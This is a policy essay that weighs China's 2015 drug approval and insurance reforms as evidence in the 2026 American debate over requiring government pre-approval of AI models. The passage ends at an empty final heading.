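# China's 2015 drug approval reforms as an argument against slow AI regulation

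## What China changed in drug approval from 2015

China began to overhaul its system for approving medicines in August 2015, and its biotech industry then grew fast. People in American policy debates now cite that growth as evidence that slow approval drives an industry to China. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a drug before a company may sell it in the United States. An "FDA for AI" would similarly require a government agency to approve an advanced AI model before its release. Opponents warn that the United States could then lose the AI race in the same way.

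### Two gates and one queue

A drug developer needs the regulator's approval twice. After laboratory work, it files a trial application (an investigational new drug application, or IND) to begin testing the drug in people. If the trials go well, it files a marketing application (a new drug application, or NDA) to sell the drug. Trials normally run in three phases over several years, and none can start until the regulator approves the trial application, so a slow decision on it delays everything after.

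In China both applications went to the China Food and Drug Administration (CFDA), which became the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) in 2018. Its reviewers work in the Center for Drug Evaluation (CDE).

By the mid-2010s the CFDA was receiving far more applications than it could process. In 2014 it received 8,868 and completed 5,261, leaving 18,597 waiting, according to official figures cited in *Improving Regulation for Innovation* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2023), an economics paper on the reform. At that pace, the CFDA would have needed three and a half years to clear the backlog, even with no new filings. The backlog peaked at almost 22,000 in September 2015, according to the CDE's *2018 Drug Review Annual Report* (2019).

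Jia and colleagues report that around 70 people were reviewing all these applications when the reform began. Low fees and light penalties gave companies little reason to hold back weak applications, and many filed them. The State Council (2015), China's cabinet, complained that companies submitted poor material that they then had to supplement "many times", and that they kept developing and filing the same generics. New cancer drugs had to wait behind copies of pills already on sale. Getting permission to start a trial took one to two years, according to Regulatory Focus' *China's Evolving Regulatory Environment* (2020).

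### Document No. 44

The State Council responded with a set of "Opinions" dated 9 August 2015, known as Document No. 44. In it, the Council told the CFDA to try to clear the backlog by the end of 2016 and, by the end of 2018, to decide applications within the prescribed time limits.

The same document set stricter standards. It redefined a "new drug" as one not yet sold anywhere, rather than one not yet sold in China, so a copy of a foreign medicine no longer counted as new. A generic now had to match the original product in quality and efficacy, whereas before it only had to imitate a drug with an existing national standard. More kinds of innovative drug became eligible for accelerated review, but the law firm Ropes & Gray noted at the time that applicants had to promise to charge no more in China than in the drug's country of origin or in comparable nearby markets.

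Document No. 44 also launched a pilot that separated drug approval from manufacturing. Until then, only a manufacturer could hold a drug approval. Under the pilot, which began in ten provinces and cities, a research institute or even an individual scientist could hold one without a manufacturing licence. The revised Drug Administration Law extended the system nationwide in 2019, as the law firm Covington explained in *China Adopts Revised Drug Administration Law* (2019). The change matters a good deal to small companies that have a promising molecule but no factory, though it doesn't affect review speed.

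### Cleaning up the trial data

The CFDA had already begun to address the quality of the applications it was reviewing. On 22 July 2015, in Notice No. 117 (2015), it ordered the companies behind 1,622 pending applications to make or import drugs to check their own trial data and report back by 25 August. According to the *Inspection Report for Drug Clinical Trial Data* (2016) from CFDI, the regulator's inspection centre, companies stood by their data in 1,094 cases and withdrew 317 applications straight away. In another 193 cases, they asked for a full or partial exemption from submitting trials.

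Inspectors then went to the hospitals and laboratories. Some of the problems they found were crude. In one trial comparing a generic with the original drug, staff had used the generic in both arms and found the two equivalent. A temperature log beginning in January 2008 was in the handwriting of an employee who joined the hospital that August. In another case, the laboratory's analysis was recorded as finished in 2010, but the machine used for it had a factory certificate from 2011.

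By the end of June 2016, inspectors had examined 68 drugs and the CFDA had rejected 30 applications. Far more companies had withdrawn applications before an inspector arrived. The trade publication BioWorld reported an official's count of 1,193 withdrawals by that date, or 83% of the applications that needed trial data. Figures like these fed a claim that four-fifths of Chinese trial data were fraudulent, which the CFDA denied. An official quoted in Outsourcing-Pharma (2016) said that some companies had withdrawn because of incomplete records or departures from good clinical practice, and that 27 applications were under investigation for suspected fraud. The official had an interest in the lower figure, and companies with something to hide had good reason to withdraw early, but a withdrawal alone does not establish whether the data were fraudulent.

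In November 2015 the CFDA announced penalties for falsified data and for substandard applications, and let companies avoid them by withdrawing pending applications. CFDA's Notice No. 63 (2017) made the applicant legally responsible for the reliability of its trial data, even where a hospital or contractor had run the trial. The 1,193 withdrawals equal only about a twentieth of the queue at its September 2015 peak, so they cannot directly explain much of its clearance. The penalties may have shortened the queue more by deterring further bad applications, though nobody seems to have measured this effect.

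### More reviewers, higher fees and a fast lane

The number of reviewing staff rose from about 70 to about 800 by 2018. Jia and colleagues attribute the expansion to higher fees for applicants, including a published fee of 192,000 yuan for a new drug's trial application. They compare the policy to the US Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992, under which drug companies' fees pay for FDA reviewers. The CDE gave a slightly different explanation, crediting a Finance Ministry pilot, in force from 2017, that let the regulator buy review work as a service and hire more flexibly. Both explanations can be true, but the Chinese arrangement seems less similar to the American one than the comparison suggests.

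Bi Jingquan, who ran the CFDA from January 2015, recalled in a 2024 speech that the agency had hired four former senior FDA reviewers as chief scientists at the CDE, with support from the Gates Foundation, and had sent staff to the United States for training every year. Jia and Wang published the speech as *Bi Jingquan on China's pharmaceutical evolution and int'l cooperation*. Rapid hiring also caused problems, because many recruits had worked for drug companies. By 2018 the CDE was reviewing the shareholdings and outside pay of staff and their relatives.

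In 2016 the CDE introduced priority review, which let reviewers take up drugs of clear clinical value ahead of applications that had arrived earlier. It admitted 313 applications to priority review in 2018. Su, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Trends and Characteristics of New Drug Approvals in China, 2011–2021* that, among drugs approved from 2017 to 2021, the median wait for a marketing decision was 14.4 months with priority review and 22.1 months without any special status. The CFDA also removed a layer of sign-off. From May 2017, its Order No. 31 (2017) let the CDE decide trial applications itself in the CFDA's name.

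### Opening to foreign trials

The old rules were especially hard on foreign drugs. A company could not test a foreign drug in China until the drug had reached the second phase of trials abroad, and it typically needed approval in another country before it could apply to sell the drug in China. In 2014 the regulator added a separate application, required even of companies that had already included Chinese patients in a multinational trial. Su and colleagues write that this step was widely considered "purely bureaucratic".

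Most of this went in 2017. On 1 June the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common technical standards for testing and registering medicines, admitted China's regulator as a member. On 8 October the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued a second set of opinions, broader than Document No. 44. Cooley's *China Issues New Policy for Drug and Medical Device Approvals* (2017) summarises its main points:

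- The regulator would accept data from multinational trials abroad if they met Chinese standards, though a drug new to China also needed evidence on ethnic differences.
- Hospitals would no longer need a special qualification to run trials, which only about 600 institutions then held.
- One ethics committee's approval would do for all the sites in a trial.
- Drugs for urgent needs could reach the market conditionally, on early or mid-stage results.

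Two days later, CFDA's Order No. 35 (2017) let companies run phase 1 trials in China at the same time as elsewhere and stopped requiring new chemical drugs and innovative biological treatments to have foreign approval first. NMPA's Notice No. 23 (2018) let companies apply to sell drugs for rare diseases, or for life-threatening diseases with no effective treatment, on foreign trial data alone if they had found no relevant ethnic differences. A separate channel for urgently needed drugs already on sale in the United States, the European Union or Japan opened in October 2018. The CDE had placed 81 drugs in it by November 2020, and 51 of them had approval by the end of 2021.

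### The implied licence

The most distinctive change to the rules for starting clinical trials was the implied licence, which lets a trial start if the regulator raises no objection within a set time. Published accounts date it anywhere from 2017 to 2019. The October 2017 opinions endorsed the idea without fixing a period. A draft law that autumn proposed 60 business days, according to Covington's *Chinese Government Initiates Significant Drug and Device Regulatory Reforms* (2017), and the CFDA released a draft notice for comment in December. None of these was binding. NMPA's Notice No. 50 (2018) brought the rule into force on 24 July 2018, the day it was published. The legislature wrote the rule into the Drug Administration Law in August 2019, which is probably why NMPA's *Policy Interpretation of the Announcement on Optimizing of the Review and Approval* (2025) gives 2019 as the starting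 date.

Under Notice No. 50, a company planning a drug's first trial normally begins by asking the CDE for a meeting. Once the company files its application, the CDE has five working days to check that the paperwork is complete. If the company hears no objection or query within 60 working days (about three months) of acceptance and payment of the fee, it may start the trial on the protocol it submitted. If the CDE finds serious defects, or inadequate protection for the people in the trial, it sends a suspension notice, and the company then needs written consent to go ahead.

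Suspensions were rare at first. Of the 157 applications the CDE had handled under the new procedure by the end of 2018, it let 148 proceed and suspended eight. The applicant withdrew the remaining one.

The American rule has the same structure but a shorter waiting period. A trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the FDA objects. Jia and colleagues point out that such a rule makes a backlog of trial applications impossible. Under the old Chinese system, a shortage of reviewers made companies wait, whereas under an implied licence it means that trials begin with less scrutiny. The rule's safety therefore depends on the reviewing office, and China hired reviewers before it adopted the rule. The CFDA's draft notice (2017) cited only "international experience" and named no country, but the Chinese rule closely resembles the FDA's.

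The implied licence covers only trials. A company still needs explicit approval before it can sell a drug. Rules in force since 2020 give the regulator 225 working days for a standard marketing application and 155 for a priority one.

China has since added a faster review track for clinical trials. After a pilot that began in July 2024, the NMPA opened a 30-working-day route in 2025 for selected innovative drugs, including some for children and for rare diseases, and for drugs in global development programmes. Companies must commit to enrolling their first Chinese patient within 12 weeks. The ordinary 60-day route remains, and the NMPA reports that reviews now average about 50 working days.

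### What happened to the waiting times

The CFDA missed the State Council's first deadline by a year. Su and colleagues report that the backlog ended at the end of 2017, and that about 4,500 applications were open at any one time after that. The CDE counted 3,440 open applications at the end of 2018, excluding those for which it was waiting on the applicant, and reported that it was by then handling more than 90% of applications on time.

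Jia and colleagues find that the average processing time for clinical trial applications fell steadily from 2015 and settled below 100 calendar days in 2019. Much of that fall came before China introduced the implied licence in July 2018, so the licence cannot have caused that part. Changes in staffing and procedure are a more likely explanation for the early gains.

At the second gate the picture depends on the starting point. Su and colleagues calculated the median number of months from filing to approval:

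| Year of approval | All new drugs | Made in China | Imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2013 | 22.1 | 32.5 | 19.9 |
| 2014–2016 | 31.5 | 34.1 | 10.0 |
| 2017–2021 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 14.5 |

The wait for approval fell by 30% from its 2011–2013 level, which Su and colleagues call the "old normal". It fell by half from 2014–2016, but those were unusually bad years. The wait shortened most for drugs made in China. One likely reason is that since July 2020 inspectors have visited the factory during the technical review instead of after it. The very low figure for imported drugs in 2014–2016 is based on fewer than twenty approvals and probably means little. The number of new drugs approved also rose, from nine in 2016 to 41 in 2017 and 70 in 2021.

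Foreign drugs also reach China sooner, though the improvement is smaller than the scale of the reform might suggest. Tang and Yang (2026), in *Regulatory reforms and the impact on overseas new drug accessibility in China*, compared foreign drugs approved in China in 2010–2017 with those approved in 2018–2025. The median review time fell from 532 to 427 days, and the median lag behind US approval fell from 1,442 to 1,188 days, which is still more than three years. Su and colleagues, who measured from a drug's first approval anywhere and stopped at 2021, found a median lag of five years and no statistically significant improvement. Review time accounts for only part of the lag. Much of the rest comes from companies applying late in China, often because they had to run a separate Chinese trial after the global ones. Tang and Yang found a median lag of about two years when companies had included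 Chinese patients in a multinational trial from the start.

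## The argument from Chinese biotech to lighter AI rules

Americans mostly debate drug approval and AI approval separately. In both debates, critics cite the FDA as a warning and China as the rival, so the two arguments are easy to combine.

### The figures on China's rise

Many of the figures come from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a congressional commission. NSCEB's January 2026 paper, *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation*, puts China's share of the global drug development pipeline at 30%, up from 6% a decade earlier. NSCEB's *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (2025) covers licensing deals, in which one company buys the right to develop or sell another's drug. Chinese companies won 5% of the deals worth at least $50 million upfront in 2022 and 42% in the first quarter of 2025. A single quarter is a small sample, but a letter from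 Representative John Moolenaar, quoted by the commentator Richard Hanania, gives a similar figure of 48% for a full year.

The commission also repeats a projection that Chinese drugs will make up 35% of FDA approvals by 2040. The share was about 5% in 2025, according to Scott Gottlieb's *China's edge over U.S. biotech* (2025). Gottlieb ran the FDA during Donald Trump's first term and is now a partner at a venture capital firm.

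Whether China or the United States leads in clinical trials depends on which trials are counted. China listed more than 7,100 trials in the World Health Organization's registry in 2024, and the United States about 6,000. In Marginal Revolution's *Montana’s SB535 and a Potential Biotech Renaissance in America*, the economist Alex Tabarrok uses a narrower measure, new commercial trials. China's share of these rose from 8% in 2013 to 30% in 2024, still behind the United States at 35%. Tabarrok adds that China approved 83 new drugs in 2024 and the FDA approved 50, but this is weaker evidence of invention because China's total may include foreign drugs that were new only to China.

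### Blaming slow American rules

The NSCEB names the 2015 reform and writes that China's approval system, once among the world's slowest, is now among the fastest. It singles out the implied licence for clinical trials and explains how starting trials sooner could lead to commercial success. A start-up that tests its drug in people sooner learns sooner whether the drug works. It can then show investors the results, raise money and license the drug to a large company while a slower American competitor is still preparing its application. Foreign companies could in theory run trials in China too, but multinationals ran only 14.3% of the trials there in 2024, so most of the benefit has gone to Chinese firms.

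Speed may also improve the drugs themselves. Hanania quotes an article by Ruxandra Teslo and Amol Punjabi on trials that hospital doctors start themselves, which take about six months to set up in China and eighteen months or more in the United States. For treatments such as CAR-T, which re-engineers a patient's immune cells to attack cancer, laboratory tests cannot settle which design is best, so a team that tries more versions in patients learns faster. RAPS's *Gottlieb calls for FDA reform, investment to counter Chinese medical innovation* quotes Gottlieb as saying that China has more than twice as many CAR-T trials under way as the United States.

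Part of Gottlieb's explanation is that Chinese discoveries are "merely cheaper", not superior, because of low-paid scientists, state subsidies and permissive rules. He calls the regulatory framework the best lever the United States has, since the country can do little about Chinese wages. He wants the FDA to require less animal testing and to let companies move from tiny first doses into a phase 1 trial without stopping to file new paperwork.

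Tabarrok goes further, writing that China is winning by "deregulation and capitalism" and praising a Montana law that lets clinics sell some drugs after phase 1, without FDA approval. He has warned for thirty years about the "invisible graveyard" of patients who die while a useful drug awaits approval. Few people notice those deaths, because nobody can identify a particular patient whom an unapproved drug would have saved. China's growing list of new drugs is much easier to see, and Tabarrok hopes it will be a "Sputnik moment" for American biotech.

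Critics of the FDA have long had to argue from estimates of what would have happened under faster rules. China appeals to them largely because it seems to offer an actual case, in which a large country changed its rules and its biotech industry then grew quickly.

### Operation TrialBlazer and other responses

The US government has largely accepted this account. On 22 June 2026 HHS, the FDA's parent department, announced Operation TrialBlazer, a plan to bring early trials back to the United States. The plan's roadmap, *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), lists China's 2015 reform among the reasons Chinese companies now get from discovery to a trial application 50% to 70% faster than companies elsewhere. In a separate notice, the FDA warned that phase 1 trials can take up to two years in the United States and nine months in China.

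The roadmap does not mainly blame the FDA's formal decision. The official American wait of 30 days is already shorter than China's ordinary 60 working days. The NSCEB found that some people in the industry did not know about the 30-day rule.

Most of the delay comes before and after that decision. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that an average of about 380 days pass between a company's request for a first meeting with the FDA and its trial application, compared with 220 in China. HHS accepts part of the blame, because the FDA never spelled out what it needs for a first trial, so companies run months of unnecessary studies. Ethics reviews and contract negotiations can then delay the first patient's enrolment by up to 13 months. HHS contrasts this with a Chinese requirement to start trials within 12 weeks, but that rule applies to China's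 newer 30-working-day route, not the ordinary one.

TrialBlazer's remedies follow from this diagnosis:

- The FDA is clarifying what a first trial application must contain, which it expects to save companies six to 12 months.
- A proposed pilot would have universities, hospital networks and contractors help companies prepare and check their applications, while the FDA reviews material as it arrives.
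- Draft guidance states that one good late-stage trial, with supporting evidence, will generally be enough for approval.

In July, Thomas Bollyky told a House subcommittee that the plan had useful elements but did not fully address the shortage of FDA staff (*Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*, 2026). The FDA's drug centre still had 18% fewer staff than at the start of the 2025 fiscal year, and its biologics centre had 16% fewer. The NSCEB also wants the FDA to fill its vacancies. China had increased its reviewing staff roughly tenfold, so the United States was trying to match China's speed without similar hiring.

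Others have suggested different policies in response to the same figures. In October the administration proposed screening or banning certain deals with Chinese life sciences companies (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026, *New scrutiny for China biotech deals*). In November the industry lobby BIO released a seven-part plan to speed up American drug development and counter China (Wu, 2026, *BIO unveils plan for US to remain biotech’s ‘global leader’*).

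### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

In the first week of May 2026, the New York Times reported that Trump was considering giving the government a veto over the public release of new AI models. The immediate worry was cybersecurity, particularly the risks from Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an executive order that would allow such models to be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

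Ross Marchand, who runs the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, objected the same day in the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026). He argued that requiring government approval had held back promising medicines and would do the same to AI. He wrote that the FDA approves about as many drugs a year as it did a decade ago, although the number in testing has risen from around 11,000 before the pandemic to more than 14,000. He expects a cautious agency to block a useful AI service on a hunch that it might one day give someone bad information.

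The newsletter Out of Control made a fuller case in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, which begins with beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. The FDA approved the first of them, propranolol, three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay cites estimates that delays to these drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that the FDA's incentives lead to such delays, because the public blames the agency for a drug that does harm but rarely for one that arrives late.

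The essay then gives several reasons why prior approval would harm AI more than medicine. A drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, whereas an AI model may be out of date in 10 to 15 months, so a review of the same length would take up far more of the model's useful life. Delaying a general-purpose model would also hold up uses throughout the economy, whereas a drug treats only particular conditions. Large companies can pay lawyers and wait for approval, while start-ups and universities often cannot. Finally, AI systems produce speech, so requiring prior approval might violate the First Amendment. The essay accepts voluntary testing, shared standards and a rapid response to specific threats.

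CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Hassett's idea also met resistance inside the White House. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed the ceremony that day. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) quotes him telling reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it." The postponement reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar", and other technology leaders, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026).

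The order Trump signed on 2 June gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a company may give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Sacks slightly overstated the order's effect when he said that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, in a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). According to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, the order provides that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. That provision would not stop a later order or law from creating such requirements.

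Sacks brought China into the argument six days later. He said on television that he thought "we could lose this AI race to China" if the United States tried to have an FDA for AI. He estimated the American lead at only six to nine months, so "every month counts". Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reported the interview.

The government nevertheless intervened in model releases that same month. It imposed export controls on Anthropic that led it to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI made major changes to a new model at the government's request. Both companies protested that the measures were excessive. On 3 July Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, told the Financial Times, "There will not be an FDA for AI". He argued that a central agency would slow AI progress because companies would need "a team of lawyers" to release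 a model, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a new regulator after all. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body that polices American stockbrokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026) describes the report, which suggested that such a body could give Anthropic and OpenAI more certainty. Companies evidently disliked unpredictable intervention as well as delay, and they had faced both even without a formal approval process.

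The administration finalised its voluntary framework in August. It excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In Congress, a House draft from June relied on private audits and gave no agency a veto over releases, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose text dates from July, would establish federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy the most advanced AI.

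### The joined argument

No prominent figure in either debate appears to have joined the two halves of the argument in print. Marchand and the Out of Control essay both argue from the FDA's record, but the essay does not mention China, and Marchand mentions it only when he warns about conflicting state laws. Sacks mentions both the FDA and China but not medicine in China. In the drug debate, Tabarrok discusses AI in Marginal Revolution's *AI and the FDA*, but only how the FDA will cope with drugs that AI discovers. Hanania comes closest, because he credits China's faster trials and also compares biotech with AI. But he draws no lesson about AI rules, and he thinks Americans worry too much about a biotech race.

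The joined version therefore belongs to nobody in particular. Put as strongly as the two halves allow, it runs as follows:

1. Slow approval held back drug development in China before 2015.
2. Removing the delay produced the boom that followed.
3. The United States lost ground because its own system stayed slow.
4. Pre-approval of AI models would cause the same kind of delay.
5. Pre-approval would therefore cede ground in AI to China.

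The first claim is the easiest to accept, given the size of the 2015 backlog. The second is much harder to establish because it requires faster approval to have been a main cause of the boom. The NSCEB attributes China's rise only "in part" to deliberate policies, and it counts state investment funds among them. Gottlieb's emphasis on cheap labour and subsidies also makes the third claim harder to accept, since a faster FDA would not have removed those advantages.

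The effect of an AI review on the American lead would depend a lot on how long the review took. China's limit for reviewing a standard drug marketing application is 225 working days, or more than ten months. If each month of review shortened American developers' lead by a month, a review that long would eliminate the six-to-nine-month lead that Sacks describes. A 30-day review would reduce that lead by between a ninth and a sixth.

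The conclusion also depends on two assumptions missing from the list, that Chinese AI developers would avoid a comparable delay and that the lost months would be hard to win back. Tabarrok gives a reason for the second when he writes of medicine that "You must build to build better". If the same is true of AI, a developer that releases a model late also loses what it would have learned from users in the meantime, and starts its next model further behind.

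## How much of the boom came from faster approval

China's drug industry grew after the approval reform, but at almost the same time the government also changed what public insurance pays for. Two groups of economists have tried to separate the causes by comparing areas of medicine that a reform affected heavily with areas it affected lightly, and they reached very different answers.

### Comparing drug categories

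The old queue delayed some kinds of drugs much longer than others, so clearing it shortened the wait by very different amounts. To use this variation, Jia and colleagues sorted applications by what each drug treats and how it works. For 109 categories covering 93% of all applications, they calculated how far the average wait for trial approval fell between 2012–2014 and 2015–2017. If approval speed matters, companies should have filed more new applications in the categories where the wait had fallen most.

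When one drug category's wait fell by 227 days more than another's (one standard deviation), its trial applications grew by 68% more in 2018–2021. The figure drops to 51% with controls for how concentrated and how novel each category was before the reform, and for its mix of new drugs and generics. Both percentages are coefficients from a logarithmic model, and converting them exactly gives 97% and 67%. The share of applications that led to a registered trial also rose, from 61% before the reform to 79% after it. Companies founded after 2015 accounted for 44% of the increase in applications, and older companies for 56%.

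The effect on novelty was less direct. Jia and colleagues count a drug as novel if it acts on a biological target that no drug registered in the United States had used before. Within a given category, faster approval made no measurable difference to novelty. But across the whole industry, the share of applications using targets already established in the United States fell by 9.2 percentage points between 2015 and 2021. They attribute 3.3 of those points to the reform, mostly through the entry of new companies, which were more likely than older ones to try new targets.

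This method compares categories with each other, so it doesn't directly show how much of the national boom came from faster approval. A rough extrapolation from the 51% estimate implies that the 197-day fall in the average category's wait raised applications by about 56%. Applications actually rose by 114%, from an average of 509 a year in 2011–2014 to 1,087 a year in 2015–2021. If the estimate is right, faster approval might therefore explain about half of the growth.

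The evidence that faster approval caused the rise in drug applications is open to doubt. Jia and colleagues report no significant link between the later cuts in waiting time and the number of applications before 2015, which supports a causal effect. But their pre-reform estimates are noisy, and the one for 2012 is as large as the one for 2018.

The more serious problem is that the insurance list changed in the same years. Jia and colleagues checked whether categories with bigger cuts in waiting time also had more drugs on the list. They found no significant correlation across 102 categories, and concluded in a later summary that the insurance change does not affect their findings. This one correlation is weak support for that conclusion, because the check counts drugs on the list, not the money that listing brought in, and the main comparison does not include insurance coverage alongside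 approval time. Cancer drugs were among the categories where the wait fell most and applications grew most, and they also gained far more from the insurance reform than other drugs did.

Jia and colleagues' evidence from the stock market has the same problem. After the reform, a company's share price rose by about 1.9% over the three days around the approval of a new drug, whereas before the reform it showed no clear response. They take this as a sign that investors saw better drugs, but investors may instead have expected insurance to start paying for them.

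### The insurance reform

China's public insurance covers more than 95% of the population and pays for medicines on the National Reimbursement Drug List (NRDL). *A Double Dose of Reform* (Barwick, Swanson and Xia, 2026) explains that the list left out innovative drugs before 2016, so patients paid the full price or went without. Since then the government has invited the makers of eligible drugs to negotiate, normally once a year, and about a quarter of negotiations fail. If the two sides agree on a lower price, insurance covers the drug nationwide and patients pay between 20% and 45% of the cost, depending on the province.

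A year's treatment with the breast cancer drug Verzenio cost 66,000 yuan before the drug joined the list in 2021. The price then fell to 21,000 yuan, of which the average patient pays 7,400. At the lower price, the manufacturer needs a little over three times as many patients to keep the same revenue.

Most drugs on the list gain far more patients than they need to make up for the lower price. Listing cut retail prices by an average of 48% and raised the quantity sold by 350%. A drug with both of these average changes would bring in about 130% more revenue. For cancer drugs, the price fell by 57% and the quantity rose by 930%. *From Free Rider to Innovator* (Barwick, Xia and Xia, 2026) estimates a somewhat lower average revenue gain of 100%, but a gain of 500% for cancer drugs. By 2024 the government was spending more than 100 billion yuan a year on negotiated drugs, compared with 66 billion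 for the entire Chinese market for innovative drugs in 2015.

To find out whether this larger market led to more research, Barwick and colleagues compared 332 disease categories. Some, such as lung, liver and kidney cancer, gained many newly insured drugs between 2016 and 2024, while others gained few or none. Clinical trials increased most for the diseases that gained the most coverage. This held after they adjusted for each disease's original market size and for changes in how many people had it.

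They then ran a placebo test on the diseases that gained no coverage. If something nationwide had caused the boom by itself, whether faster approval, more scientists or general optimism about biotech, trials for these diseases should also have increased after 2015, but they did not. This is probably the best evidence that faster approval alone was not enough to produce the boom.

Barwick and colleagues' argument from timing is weaker. They find that Chinese trial numbers diverged from the American trend in 2016–2017, and they write that this points "squarely" to the insurance reform. But the first round of negotiations, in 2016, added only three drugs to the insurance list, and the second added 36. The drug regulator was also clearing its backlog in those same two years.

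### Dividing up the growth in cancer trials

Barwick and colleagues also estimate how much each cause contributed to cancer research, the largest area. According to Stanford SCCEI's *China Is Now a Global Drug Innovation Powerhouse*, a summary of the study, China had 1,004 more cancer trials in 2024 than in 2016. The estimates divide them roughly as follows:

| Cause | Share of the increase | Trials |
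|---|---|---|
| Insurance reform | 43% | 439 |
| Scientific knowledge and returning talent | 24% | about 240 |
| Venture capital | 19% | about 190 |
| Trial application reform, ICH membership and industrial policy together | under 1% | fewer than 10 |
| Unexplained | 13–14% | about 130 |

The 19% attributed to venture capital is new. In June, *How China became a global pharmaceutical powerhouse* (Barwick, Xia and Xia, 2026) still left about a third of the increase unexplained. Adding venture capital makes the account look more complete, but it is hard to treat as a separate cause. Investors fund a company because they expect it to get a drug approved and sell it, so some of the 19% may be due to the approval reform or the insurance reform.

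Barwick and colleagues attribute less than 1% of the growth in trials to the approval reform, but in the same column they estimate that clearing the backlog raised trial counts by 8%. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and they do not explain the difference. Part of it arises because the 8% is an increase in the number of trials, while the figure in the table is a share of growth. Chinese trials increased by 172% relative to American ones, so an 8% increase would account for only about a twentieth of that growth.

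That still leaves a gap between 5% and less than 1%. The table covers only cancer, and it starts in 2016, when the regulator was already working through the queue. Clearing a backlog also releases delayed trials only once, which would do little to raise the count in 2024. These are likely explanations for the gap, but they are not in the paper. The estimate mostly concerns the backlog and may not capture other parts of the reform, such as priority review or the freedom to hold a drug approval without owning a factory.

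The economist Florian Ederer reviewed the study at a conference in January, before the venture capital estimate appeared. He called it "a big, careful, and important paper" in *Discussion of “From Free Rider to Innovator”* (2026), but pointed out that the insurance reform coincided with other reforms and with geopolitical shifts. He suggested comparing diseases that had similar changes in their application backlog but different insurance coverage, which would separate the two reforms much more cleanly than either study has. He also asked for uncertainty ranges for the shares, but Barwick and colleagues' July column still gives none.

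Ederer's other main criticism is that the division assumes the causes' effects add up. Suppose a company will start a trial only if approval is quick and insurance will pay for the drug. The trial would not happen if either reform were missing, so each reform is fully responsible for it. A table whose shares add up to 100% can count that trial only once, so it may understate the approval reform's effect.

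The model that Jia and colleagues use gives a reason to expect this kind of interaction. In it, a drug's expected profit is its eventual earnings divided by (1 + r)^g, where r is the interest rate and g is the wait in years, so a shorter wait adds more profit when the market is larger.

By the same formula, the size of the market seems to have mattered more than the delay. Companies saved roughly 400 days on the trial application and, for drugs made in China, about 17 months on the marketing application. At an interest rate of 10%, getting the money that much sooner makes it worth about 27% more, and at 20% about 59% more. Joining the insurance list doubled a drug's revenue on average and multiplied a cancer drug's by six. The formula understates how much waiting hurts a start-up, which may run out of money before the regulator answers.

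### Could the insurance reform have worked without faster approval?

The best reply for the approval reform is that insurance can pay only for drugs the regulator has approved. Most drugs that qualify for negotiation do so because the regulator approved them, either as new molecules or for a new use, within the previous five years. With few new approvals, the government would have had little to negotiate over.

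Insurance coverage now follows approval closely. In the 2024 round, drugs joined the insurance list an average of 17 months after approval, and half of them within a year, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *China on the Move*. China Daily's *Domestic drugmakers take center stage in development, innovation* gives the example of Sycume, Innovent's drug for thyroid eye disease. It went from trial application to marketing approval in about three years and three months, and insurance covered it nine months after its approval in March 2025. Under the old system, the typical waits for the regulator's two decisions added up to about four years, not counting the trials.

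Barwick and colleagues measure the insurance reform by the number of drugs on the insurance list for each disease. If faster approval gave the negotiators more drugs to consider, the estimated effect of insurance will include some of the effect of faster approval.

The reply is persuasive, but the placebo test limits what it can show. The regulator sped up approvals for all diseases, but trials did not increase for those that gained no insurance coverage. This suggests that faster approval did little where nobody was going to pay for the resulting drugs, though some of those diseases may have had no promising drugs to test. China provides no example of insurance expanding while the old approval queue remained, so it is hard to tell directly how much of the insurance reform's effect depended on faster approval.

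Neither reform explains why domestic companies produced 88% of the increase in private-sector trials after 2015, since foreign companies could also use the faster approval process and negotiate for a place on the list. Cheaper research and returning scientists probably contributed. The breakdown of cancer trials also doesn't cover the licensing deals that worry American politicians. A foreign company that licenses a Chinese drug usually pays for the right to sell it outside China, where Chinese insurance is irrelevant.

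Vokinger, Li and Wouters, in *The Rise of Drug Innovation in China*, attribute the boom to research spending, international partnerships and regulatory reform, without ranking them. The approval reform very likely helped, and the insurance reform probably could not have worked nearly as well without it. But the evidence does not show that the approval reform was the main cause. Available estimates of its share of the growth range from less than 1% to perhaps half, and the high estimate comes from a study that did not properly separate the effects of the approval and insurance reforms.

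### What slows American trials

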